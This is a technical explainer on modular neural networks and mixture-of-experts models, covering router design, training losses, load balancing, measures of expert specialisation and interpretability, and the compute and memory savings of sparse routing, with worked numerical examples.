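# Modular Neural Networks: Interpretability, Error Attribution and Transfer

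## What a modular neural network is and what it is hoped to offer

A modular neural network consists of separate sub-networks, called modules, and a router that selects which modules process each input. Each module has its own weights, and an engineer can run, study or replace it separately from the others. The most common design is the mixture of experts, which arranges several modules, called experts, in parallel. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) presented it as a way to train many separate networks so that each learns to handle a subset of the training cases. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), it has since become the dominant choice for scaling up large language models.

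A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The calculation runs through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes on one number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. A dense network, the opposite of a modular one, uses all of its weights on every input.

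A dense neural network for reading handwritten digits takes an image and gives a probability for each of the ten digits, using all its weights for every image. Krishnamurthy and Watkins, in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* (2021), built a modular version with five experts and a router, which they call a gate. All six were small image-processing networks, trained together on about 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An even division of labour would give each expert two digits, but nothing in the design forces that division, and in practice training often does not produce it.

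### How the router combines the experts

For an input x, the router produces one weight for each expert, and the network's output is the weighted sum of what the experts produce:

y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, pᵢ(x) is the router's weight for that expert, and the sum runs over all the experts. The weights are positive and add up to one. A simple router multiplies the input by a trained table of numbers to get a score for each expert, then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into these weights.

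Suppose the image shows a 7 and the router's weights for the five experts are 0.02, 0.05, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.03. Expert 3 gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.9, expert 4 gives it 0.6, and the other three give it 0.1 each. The network's probability for a 7 is then 0.76. Experts 3 and 4 contribute nearly all of that, but all five experts had to run.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, removed most of that work by keeping only the k highest scores. Their router sets every other score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights exactly zero, and an expert with zero weight need not run. With k = 2 in the digit example, only experts 3 and 4 of the five run, with weights of about 0.78 and 0.22, and the probability for a 7 becomes 0.83. Running only the selected parts of a network is called conditional computation. The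 original design allows a rougher version of it because many of the weights are small enough to neglect, as Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023) point out in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*.

### Where modules occur

In the digit classifier, the mixture is the whole model. Each expert takes the full image and gives a complete answer, which can be checked against the correct digit. Shazeer and colleagues instead built on earlier work that used a mixture as one layer inside a larger network. Their layer had up to thousands of experts and ran once for each position in a text, selecting experts separately each time.

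Current language models follow this second pattern. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list twice. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token by itself. A mixture-of-experts transformer replaces the feed-forward network with many, called experts, and its router picks a few of them for each token. Among the models that Herbst and colleagues compared, Mixtral-8x7B uses a quarter of the experts in a layer and Qwen3-30B-A3B about 6 per cent. Each expert outputs a list of numbers rather than an answer. These numbers are added to the residual stream and affect the next word only in combination with everything the other layers add.

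Engineers can also add modules to a finished model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that they train while leaving the original model unchanged, so each new task requires storing only an adapter, not another copy of the whole model. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes a case in which researchers had no labelled data for parsing Guaraní, a South American language. They trained one module for Guaraní and another for parsing, then used the two together. This required no learned router, since a person can specify in advance which modules a task needs.

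In the loosest sense, a module is a group of neurons that researchers find in an ordinary network after training. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite studies that clustered neurons and found a modular pattern in networks not designed to have one. They also cite contrary evidence from a study in which networks tended not to reuse the same sub-network for similar sub-tasks. These clusters have no router, and their boundaries depend on the method used to find them.

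### Why dense networks are hard to read

Much of the interest in modules comes from a difficulty with dense networks that is usually explained by superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". A layer with n neurons has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can give each feature one of these directions, but the features then interfere somewhat, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each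 was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so they seldom interfere with one another, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, treats them as the natural candidates for sharing dimensions.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition would produce such neurons, but it is not the only possible cause. For example, a language model might have a single neuron that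 either fires or does not, and four features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

Elhage and colleagues expected mixtures of experts to have less superposition than dense networks. Neurons that respond to German need not run on French text, and a model that skips idle neurons can have more neurons for the same amount of computation, so it has less need to make features share them. Bricken and colleagues later trained networks with very few active neurons and eliminated superposition, but many neurons remained polysemantic. They concluded that changing the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic.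 This leaves open the more practical question of whether routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues used a method that leaves the model unchanged. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary: x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where x is the list of activations, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) is its strength on the given input. Training penalises both the difference between x and its reconstruction and the total strength of the features in use, so most strengths end up at zero. They trained theirs on eight billion samples and analysed in detail a dictionary of 4,096 features drawn from a layer of 512 neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes much the same technique. The method takes a lot of computation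 because each layer needs its own autoencoder, and researchers end up studying an approximation of the model.

Several researchers have since questioned whether interpreting a dense model requires looking beyond its individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's workings as sparse autoencoders do. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in the dense model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that mixtures of experts look roughly similar. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as a single function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons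 add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. Even if individual neurons are readable, there may be too many to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to predict almost as well as before, and found that the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. If dense networks are as readable as Cammarata believes, modular ones offer less of an advantage.

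### The hopes

Krishnamurthy and co-authors set out the case for modular networks in the 2021 and 2023 papers and in a set of talk slides, *Towards Interpretability and Transferability in Mixture of Experts*. Six hopes stand out:

- Cheaper inference. Inference is the use of a network after training, and conditional computation cuts the work that each input requires.
- A learned problem decomposition. The router might discover a sensible way to split the task, with each expert learning a simpler function than the whole.
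- Errors that someone can assign to a part. When the network gives a wrong answer, an engineer could trace it to the router or to a particular module and repair that alone.
- Transfer. A module that has learned a sub-task could serve in another network that needs the same skill.
- Continual learning. Engineers could add modules for new tasks and reuse old ones, without training the whole network again.
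- Modules for different kinds of data. One network could hold differently built experts for images, text and sound.

The papers mention further benefits, including training experts in parallel and needing less data. Krishnamurthy and Watkins were themselves wary of the claimed benefits. After describing how errors might be traced, they write, "Wouldn't that be nice?" and then test whether it works.

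The hoped-for benefits do not all require the same thing of the router. Reducing computation at inference requires only that the router give most modules a weight of zero, and a mixture can save just as much computation when no one can make sense of how it divides the inputs. Transfer depends on what each module has learned. An expert that answers "4" to every image is easy to understand but useless for transfer, because the router does all the recognising of 4s. One of Krishnamurthy's research questions is whether one decomposition can serve both interpretability and transfer, or whether each needs its own.

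### Two meanings of "interpretable"

The word "interpretable" covers two of these hopes. It can mean that a person can understand what a network's parts do, or that a person can assign the network's errors to its parts. Bricken and colleagues use the first sense when they set out to learn the function of each component and how the components interact. Krishnamurthy and Watkins, who note how little agreement there is about the term, use the second and define it as "the data driven ability to attribute errors for debugging". They expect this ability to follow from a division that people can understand, in which the router divides the inputs by some natural rule, such as different experts for different digits, or the experts learn sub-tasks that do not overlap.

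Either property can exist without the other. Suppose one expert in the digit classifier receives all the 7s, half the 4s and a few 0s, so nobody can say what it is for. The router picks one expert per image, and the network misreads a 4 as a 9. An engineer can run the same image through the other four experts. If one of them reads it correctly, a different choice by the router would have prevented the error. If none does, the fault lies with the modules. The engineer needs only the five answers and the correct label to do this, and doesn't need to know what any expert has learned.

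Knowing what each expert does is not enough to determine which part of the network is at fault for an error. Suppose one expert handles 4s and 6s, another handles 7s and 9s, and the router blends them in equal parts. Shown a badly written 4, the first expert gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and the second gives 9 a probability of 0.9. The blend comes to 0.30 for 4 and 0.45 for 9, so the network answers 9. More weight on the first expert would have corrected the answer, but so would a higher probability for 4 from the first expert or a lower one for 9 from the second. An engineer can adopt a convention for assigning fault, such as blaming the router whenever some other choice among the existing experts would have worked.

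This gap is wider in language models. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert that has the very clear job of closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. But when the model leaves a bracket open, that expert's output is one term in a sum over every layer, and no label marks it as right or wrong.

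## How a router and its modules divide a problem between them

In an ordinary mixture of experts, the way inputs are divided among the experts is a by-product of training, and nobody decides it. Training adjusts the router and the experts together to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. How the experts divide the inputs depends partly on how the loss corrects each expert.

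### Three losses from 1991

Jacobs and colleagues compared three losses. In the table below, d is the desired output for one training case, oᵢ is the output of expert i and pᵢ is the router's weight for that expert. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as oᵢ changes, and training moves oᵢ in the direction opposite to the gradient.

| Loss | Formula | Gradient for expert i |
|---|---|---|
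| Shared residual | (d − Σ pⱼoⱼ)² | −2pᵢ(d − Σ pⱼoⱼ) |
| Separate answers | Σ pⱼ(d − oⱼ)² | −2pᵢ(d − oᵢ) |
| Log-likelihood | −log Σ pⱼ exp(−½(d − oⱼ)²) | −hᵢ(d − oᵢ) |

In the last row, hᵢ = pᵢ exp(−½(d − oᵢ)²) / Σ pⱼ exp(−½(d − oⱼ)²), which is expert i's share of the sum inside the logarithm.

Suppose the desired output is 1, expert 1 gives 1, expert 2 gives 3, and the router weights them equally. The blend is 2, which is too high by 1. Under the shared-residual loss both experts have the same gradient, so training lowers both outputs by the same amount. If the router's weights stay fixed, training stops when expert 1 gives 0 and expert 2 gives 2. The blend is then correct even though both experts are wrong, including expert 1, which was right at the start. Changing one expert's output changes the residual and therefore every other expert's gradient. Jacobs and colleagues call this a strong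 coupling and note that it tends to produce solutions that use many experts for each case.

With separate answers, expert 1 has no error, while expert 2's output moves towards 1. The other experts can change the size of expert 2's correction through its weight pᵢ, but they cannot reverse its direction. The competition comes from the router. If eᵢ is the squared error of expert i and ē is the weighted average of all the experts' errors, the gradient for expert i's router score is pᵢ(eᵢ − ē). Training therefore raises the score of any expert whose error is below average. That expert then gets larger corrections on similar cases and improves on them further.

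A weakness of the separate-answers loss is that the worse expert learns faster early in training. If two equally weighted experts miss the answer by 2 and by 3, for example, their gradients have sizes 2 and 3. Under the log-likelihood loss, the same experts have h values of about 0.92 and 0.08 and gradients of about 1.85 and 0.23. The better expert therefore learns about eight times as fast, and the other remains free to learn different cases. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, interpret hᵢ as the probability that expert i generated the desired output. They show that the gradient for each router score is proportional to the difference between pᵢ and hᵢ, so the router learns to predict which expert will do best.

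Jacobs and colleagues tested the log-likelihood loss on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers. Each vowel was described by two frequencies, and each expert could draw only one straight line between classes. At first all the experts moved towards the same compromise line. Once an expert happened to receive more error from one pair of vowels than from the other, it began to specialise in that pair. Mixtures of four and eight experts needed about 1,100 passes through the data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for ordinary networks, and all the systems classified 90 per cent of the test cases correctly. In every run, though, the router ended up giving only two or three experts weights above zero. That was enough for this problem, but it becomes a fault when a problem needs more experts than the router uses.

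Jacobs and Jordan trained a mixture of three experts on two tasks: naming one of nine objects and locating it in one of nine positions. One expert had no hidden layer, which suited it to the simpler task of locating the object. Training always assigned the location task to that expert and the naming task to a larger one. The router's only input was a signal indicating which task to perform, so it did not have to learn that there were two tasks.

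The mixture layers of language models blend the outputs of the experts selected for a token, and training compares only the model's final prediction with the correct token. The selected experts are therefore coupled, much as they are under the shared-residual loss. The other two losses cannot be applied directly to such a layer, because no one knows what each expert in the middle of a network should output.

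### Assigning examples and training modules in turn

Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, avoided the need for a desired output for each module by scoring whole choices of modules. If a is one such choice, the probability of the correct output y for input x is

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) p(a | x)

where p(a | x) is the router's probability of making that choice and p(y | x, a) is the probability that the network then gives to the correct output. The sum is usually too large to compute. Their image classifier picked two of ten modules in each of five layers, which allows 10¹⁰ ordered choices. They used a version of expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between estimating which module should handle each example and improving the modules given those estimates. In their language experiment it worked as follows:

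1. Assign each training example a random choice of modules.
2. For a small batch of examples, draw ten other choices from the router's probabilities. Out of these and the current choice, keep the one with the highest p(y | x, a) p(a | x).
3. Keep all assignments fixed for 15 training steps. In these steps, train the modules on the examples assigned to them and train the router to predict the assignments.
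4. Return to step 2 with another batch.

The network needs many steps between reassignments to avoid module collapse, in which the router sends nearly everything to one or a few modules. Fixed assignments probably help by giving every module time to learn from its own examples before the router can stop sending it any.

On the Penn Treebank, a collection of about 0.9 million words, Kirsch and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. A network that picked one of 15 modules for each word reached 229.7. A network with one fixed module reached 247.4, and one with three fixed modules and about three times the computation reached 241.3. Picking three of 15 modules gave 246.5, so using more modules per word did not help. All the modules remained in use without any added penalty. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes,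 modular networks fitted the training images better than an ordinary network but did no better on new ones, because the router had overfitted.

### What joint training finds on simple images

Krishnamurthy and Watkins asked whether training divides a problem in a way a person would recognise. They first used points in a plane that formed six clouds, one for each class, with a router and experts that could draw only straight boundaries. In repeated runs with two experts and the shared-residual loss, the router consistently sent all the points of a class to the same expert, and each expert learned its own set of classes.

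They also tried separate answers, expectation-maximisation, and a variant that blends the experts' outputs before turning them into probabilities. None of these consistently split the classes cleanly. This is surprising, since the 1991 analysis suggests that the shared-residual loss should be the worst at dividing a problem. But competition only favours using one expert for each case, and it does not require each expert's cases to belong to the same classes.

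The split was no longer clean on real images. In the MNIST digit classifier described earlier, the router used only three of the five experts and sent most images to one of them. It divided the 7s and the 9s between two experts. Krishnamurthy and Watkins then combined six classes of clothing from FashionMNIST, a similar set of small images, with six classes of digits, expecting a mixture of experts to separate such different images. One expert handled both sandals and the digit 4, and another handled a mix of clothing and digits.

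There were three possible explanations for why joint training had not produced a clean division: such a division might be slower to learn, it might lead to more errors, or joint training might fail to find it. To test the first two, the researchers trained five experts separately, each on one pair of digits, and froze them. A new router learned to send each digit to the right expert, which showed that a router could learn a clean division. They then froze this router and trained five new experts with it. For comparison, they trained another set of experts with a frozen router from ordinary joint training.

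Krishnamurthy and colleagues reported the results in 2023, averaged over five runs. On MNIST, the clean division had a test error of 0.08 and a training loss of 0.05, compared with 0.12 and 0.19 for the division from joint training. On the combined clothing and digits, the errors were 0.10 for the clean division and 0.15 for the other. In the 2021 experiments, the clean division also sped up learning on MNIST. It therefore had no disadvantage that could explain why joint training did not find it.

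The test doesn't show that dividing the digits cleanly caused the improvement, because the clean division used all five experts and the other used only three. Each expert was very small, with five neurons in its first hidden layer, so two extra experts could have made a large difference. A fairer comparison would use a division that uses all five experts equally but gives each one a mix of digits.

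To see how joint training might go wrong, Krishnamurthy and Watkins trained two experts at different learning rates on the six clouds of points. Over ten runs, the faster expert improved first and received more of the data throughout training, leaving the slower one little to learn from. Experts in an ordinary mixture share a learning rate, but lucky starting weights could give one of them a similar lead. Shazeer and colleagues had described the same feedback in their much larger language models, where the experts that the router favoured trained faster, so it selected them even more. The experiment makes this explanation plausible for MNIST but doesn't prove it, because the difference in speed was artificial and the data were very simple.

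### Two ways for the division to fail

One of the two extreme failures Krishnamurthy and Watkins identified is complete module collapse, in which one expert learns all the classes and the router sends every input to it. The output then no longer depends on the router, and the mixture is equivalent to a single network.

In the opposite failure, an expert gives the same answer to every input, like the one described earlier that always answers "4". If all the experts do this, the router does all the classifying, and accuracy can still be high. The digit experiments made this failure easier because the router's first hidden layer had 128 neurons and each expert's had five.

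### Measuring the division

Kirsch and colleagues introduced two metrics based on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a set of probabilities is H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 when one option is certain and 2 when four options are equally likely.

- Per-sample entropy, Hₛ, is the entropy of the router's weights for one input, averaged over all N inputs: Hₛ = (1/N) Σ H(p(xₙ)). A low value means that the router chooses decisively.
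- Utilisation entropy, Hᵤ, averages the router's weights over all the inputs first and then takes the entropy: Hᵤ = H((1/N) Σ p(xₙ)). A high value means that the experts have roughly equal shares of the work.

Neither measure takes account of what the inputs are. Krishnamurthy and colleagues added the mutual information between the selected expert E and the class Y, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other:

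I(E;Y) = H(E) + H(Y) − H(E,Y)

The table shows the three measures for a mixture of four experts with four equally likely classes, so H(Y) = 2 bits. In the second row, E is an expert drawn at random according to the router's weights.

| How the router divides the inputs | Hₛ | Hᵤ | I(E;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert gets everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four experts share every input equally | 2 | 2 | 0 |
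| Each input goes to one expert, evenly but regardless of class | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Two experts get two classes each | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each expert gets one class | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When two experts get two classes each, H(E) is 1 bit. There are four equally likely combinations of expert and class, so H(E,Y) is 2 bits and I(E;Y) = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 bit. When four experts get one class each, H(E) rises to 2 bits and H(E,Y) stays at 2, so I(E;Y) = 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. When the router ignores the class, there are 16 equally likely combinations, so I(E;Y) = 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

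Mutual information cannot exceed H(Y), so its maximum here is 2 bits. It reaches that maximum when each expert handles a single class, but the router may then be doing all the classification. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that the dependence is higher in this case, yet they still treat higher values as better. The measure can therefore reveal module collapse, but not a router that does all the classification itself.

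H(Y) − I(E;Y) is more informative because it measures how much of the classification remains for the experts. With four equally common classes, it is 2 bits when one expert gets everything, 1 bit when two experts get two classes each, and zero when each expert gets one class. Having fewer experts than classes also limits the second failure. With five experts and ten equally common digits, I(E;Y) cannot exceed log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, while H(Y) is about 3.32 bits, so the experts must supply at least 1 bit of any perfect classification. Running each expert on inputs from every class tests directly whether it always gives the same answer.

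### Equal use and meaningful division

The usual protection against collapse is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training adds to the main loss to push the router towards using all experts about equally. Shazeer and colleagues defined the importance of an expert as the sum of its router weights over a batch of inputs. Their penalty is

L = w · (σ/μ)²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the experts' importance values and w sets the strength of the penalty. Since an expert could still get a few inputs with large weights while another got many with small ones, they added a second penalty of the same form for the estimated number of inputs sent to each expert.

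They tested the penalties on a language model with 256 experts. Without them, the busiest expert had nearly 18 times the average load, and the test perplexity was 39.8. With one or both penalties, the busiest expert had at most about 1.5 times the average load, and perplexity fell to about 35.6. The strength of the penalties hardly affected perplexity over the range tested.

A later form of this penalty, which *MoE Routing Testbed* (discussed below) also uses, is N Σ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ is its average router weight. With four experts, it equals 1 when use is even and 4 when one expert gets every token with full weight. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, warns that too much weight on the penalty makes the model worse, while too little makes training unstable and leaves experts underused. *Robust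 Experts* (2025) directly rewards high utilisation entropy for the same purpose.

All these penalties depend only on how much work each expert gets, not on whether the inputs it receives have anything in common. A router could minimize them by assigning images to experts by brightness, if that used every expert equally, or by giving every expert the same weight on every input. *Rethinking Gating Mechanism in Sparse MoE* (2025) argues that the penalty encourages such equal weights, but its derivation concerns totals over a batch. A router that sends each of four equally common classes to its own expert produces the same even totals without blending experts.

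When Krishnamurthy and Watkins added the importance penalty to their digit classifier, the router used all five experts. But it still split the 7s between experts 1 and 2, and the 2s between experts 2 and 3. The division was better than before, but less clean than the one based on pairs of digits.

### Remedies and their results

Krishnamurthy and co-authors proposed three further ways to improve the division. The simplest is dual-temperature training, which Krishnamurthy describes in the talk slides. The router learns from its ordinary weights, while the experts learn from softened weights, computed by dividing the router's scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before applying the softmax. Two experts with scores of 3 and 0 would normally have weights of 0.95 and 0.05. With T = 3, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, so the neglected expert gets much larger corrections. Dual-temperature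 training prevented module collapse, but it did not make the router use the experts equally and was not significantly more accurate than the importance penalty.

Attentive gating lets the router use what the experts have computed. The router turns its hidden activations into a list of numbers, Q, and each expert's hidden activations into another, Kᵢ. The weights are softmax(Q·Kᵢ/√h), where h is the length of the lists. An expert gets a high weight when its list matches the router's. Every expert must run before the weights can be computed, so attentive gating saves no computation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues kept the trained experts and trained an ordinary router to work with them, to avoid running every expert. They call this step distillation.

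The sample-similarity penalty uses the differences between images. For each pair of images x and x′ in a batch, its value is

‖x − x′‖² · [βₛ P(same)/M − β_d P(different)/(M² − M)]

Here ‖x − x′‖² is the squared distance between the images, M is the number of experts, P(same) and P(different) are the probabilities that the two images go to the same expert or to different ones, and βₛ and β_d set the strength of each part. Sending two very different images to the same expert raises the penalty, and separating them lowers it. Two nearly identical images add almost nothing to the penalty whichever experts they go to, so it keeps similar images together only indirectly.

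Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared these methods using five experts on the full MNIST set and 20 experts on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The highest possible utilisation entropy is 2.32 bits for MNIST and 4.32 bits for CIFAR-100.

| Method | MNIST error | MNIST Hᵤ | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 Hᵤ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.096 | – | 0.575 | – |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.038 | 2.17 | 0.460 | 1.02 |
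| Importance penalty | 0.032 | 2.32 | 0.483 | 3.98 |
| Similarity penalty | 0.029 | 2.25 | 0.457 | 1.28 |
| Attentive gate | 0.033 | 2.06 | 0.450 | 2.18 |
| Attentive gate and importance penalty | 0.035 | 2.27 | 0.447 | 4.14 |
| Attentive gate and similarity penalty | 0.032 | 2.32 | 0.451 | 3.36 |
| Distilled from attentive gate and importance penalty | 0.030 | 2.32 | 0.531 | 3.84 |
| Distilled from attentive gate and similarity penalty | 0.028 | 2.32 | 0.482 | 2.54 |

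On MNIST the differences between the mixtures are small. Errors varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.009, about as large as most of the gaps in the table. The ordinary mixture also did much better than in the earlier experiment, with a utilisation entropy equivalent to about 4.5 equally used experts. It had six times as many training images, and the table shows the run with the lowest training error out of ten. Joint training on MNIST therefore risks poor use of experts but does not always cause it.

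The methods differ more clearly on CIFAR-100. The ordinary mixture used the equivalent of two of its 20 experts. The importance penalty raised that to about 16, but the error also rose, from 0.460 to 0.483, so equal use made this network slightly worse. The similarity penalty barely changed the number of experts in use or the error. Combining the attentive gate with the importance penalty gave both nearly equal use and the lowest error, 0.447, though the advantage over the ordinary mixture is small. Distillation removed this advantage, leaving both distilled networks with higher errors than the ordinary mixture, although the paper states that distillation does not reduce performance.

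The similarity penalty has one clear advantage, which is that it can use fewer experts. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave the MNIST mixture 15 experts, the importance penalty spread the digits over all 15, while the similarity penalty used only some of them. However, according to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, a mixture should group cases in which one simple model can predict the output from the input, rather than group similar inputs. Two inputs that look alike may need different models.

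### Learned divisions beside known ones

With real images, nobody knows what the best division is. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) avoided this problem by generating data from known rules. In the simplest version, each case consisted of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c for the rule that applied. The correct answer was αx₁ + βx₂, with different values of α and β for each rule. The number of modules always equalled the number of rules, so the ideal division was one module per rule.

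They trained about 20,000 models, with between 2 and 32 rules, and compared four designs:

- a single network that received the numbers and the rule label;
- a modular network whose modules and router received both;
- a modular network whose router saw only the rule label;
- a modular network with a fixed, perfect assignment of rules to modules.

The perfect assignment performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was greatest when there were many rules. With few rules, a single network often did at least as well as a modular one. The ordinary modular network generally did only slightly better than the single network. Its modules specialised poorly, and both specialisation and collapse got worse as the number of rules grew.

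Restricting the router to the rule label helped only a little. The label was all the information the router needed, yet joint training still failed to match each rule to its own module. This supports Krishnamurthy and Watkins's explanation that the problem comes from training the router and modules together. Mittal and colleagues used blended outputs, no load-balancing loss and little tuning, so a better training method might have closed part of the gap.

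Mittal and colleagues also used mutual information, but between the choice of module and the rule. The highest value indicates a useful division in this case, because a module that handles one rule must still calculate the answer from the two numbers. In the digit experiments, the class was the answer, so a router that identified it left nothing for the expert to compute. Mutual information is therefore a better guide when the choice of module is compared with a sub-task rather than with the final answer.

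Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, extended the comparison with a known division to language models. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including Thai, Hebrew and Korean. Each model had 32 experts and used four for each token, so each language could have four experts of its own. They measured specialisation as the share of each expert's tokens that came from its most common language, averaged over the experts.

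Load balancing and specialisation conflicted most when the balancing penalty applied to one sequence at a time. If a sequence is entirely in Thai, using the experts equally requires the router to spread Thai over all 32 of them. If the penalty applies to a batch of 64 sequences in several languages, each language can keep its own experts while total use remains even. Across 98 training configurations, Falke and colleagues found that the number of sequences the penalty covered mattered far more than which of four balancing methods they used. Balancing over more sequences gave no benefit when each expert could process only a limited number of tokens and the excess tokens were skipped.

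The effect of balancing over more sequences also appeared in a model with 9.6 billion parameters. Balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences gave almost identical use of the experts, but the model predicted text better as the number of sequences rose. The improvement was largest on specialised text such as mathematics and scientific papers. So even in large models, two routers can use their experts equally and still differ in how well they divide the work.

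Researchers have also begun to measure and encourage specialisation more directly. Falke and colleagues cite three papers from 2025 (Guo et al., Lv et al. and Omi et al.) that use the consistency of routing, the size of experts' activations and the similarity of experts' outputs. Falke and colleagues find these measures hard to interpret, so they built a test with a known division.

When Falke and colleagues sent every token to the experts for its language, the model did worse than with a learned router. Digits, punctuation and many names occur in all eight languages, so there is little reason to learn them eight times. The model did best when they fixed the experts for only the most language-specific half of the tokens and let the router choose freely for the rest. It then beat every fully learned router they tested.

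## What is saved by running only some of the modules

*Conditional computation in neural networks* (Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of conditional computation: a network can process only some of the tokens, run only some parts of a layer, or skip whole layers. A mixture of experts saves computation by running only some parts of a layer.

### One token's path through a layer

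Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, each with a router and 128 experts. A token reaches the router as a list x of 2,048 numbers. As Yoon, Wang and colleagues describe in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), the router scores all 128 experts and selects the eight with the highest scores. Only those eight process x, and the layer combines their outputs in a weighted sum.

Each expert consists of three tables of 2,048 by 768 weights, or about 4.7 million weights in total (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Opportunistic Expert Activation*). The experts in all 48 layers therefore hold about 29.0 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters. The remaining 1.5 billion belong mostly to attention and the vocabulary, and they count as active for every token. Running eight experts per layer adds 1.8 billion, for a total of 3.3 billion active parameters.

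Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. For Qwen3-30B-A3B this comes to 6.6 billion operations, compared with 61 billion for a dense model of the same total size. Only a sixteenth of the experts run, but the saving is about ninefold because attention and the other shared parts always run. Scoring the experts adds less than 1 per cent to the operations needed to run eight of them. These figures leave out the operations that compare each token with earlier ones in the attention step. Their number grows with the length of the text and routing does not reduce it, so the relative saving is smaller on long documents.

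Comparing a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model that has the same number of active parameters shows what the idle weights contribute, since both use about the same compute per token. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) compares two such models, each with 1 billion active parameters and trained on 130 billion tokens. The mixture, which had 14 billion parameters in total, scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the dense model scored 33.0. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the mixture scored 5.2 and the dense model 2.7. The additional weights therefore improved the model with almost no extra compute per token.

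Mixture-of-experts models are more delicate to train than dense models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that they overfit more than dense models when training repeats the same data. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) shows that the best learning rate and batch size change with the fraction of active parameters, so engineers cannot just copy the settings of a dense model.

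### Memory and batches

Routing reduces the operations per token but not the memory required. All 30.5 billion weights have to be in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. At two bytes per weight they take up 61 gigabytes, while a dense model with 3.3 billion parameters would need less than 7.

It also saves less time than the operation count suggests. A server usually handles a batch of requests together. While generating text, it produces one token for each request at every step, and it must read from memory the weights of every expert that at least one token selects. If routing is uniform and independent, one token misses a given expert with probability 1 − 8/128, and all B tokens in the batch miss it with probability (1 − 8/128)^B. The expected share of experts that the server must read is therefore

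1 − (1 − 8/128)^B

| Tokens in the batch | Share of experts read | Experts read | Tokens per expert read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8 | 1 |
| 16 | 64% | 82 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 87% | 112 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 98% | 126 | 4.1 |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 128 | 16 |

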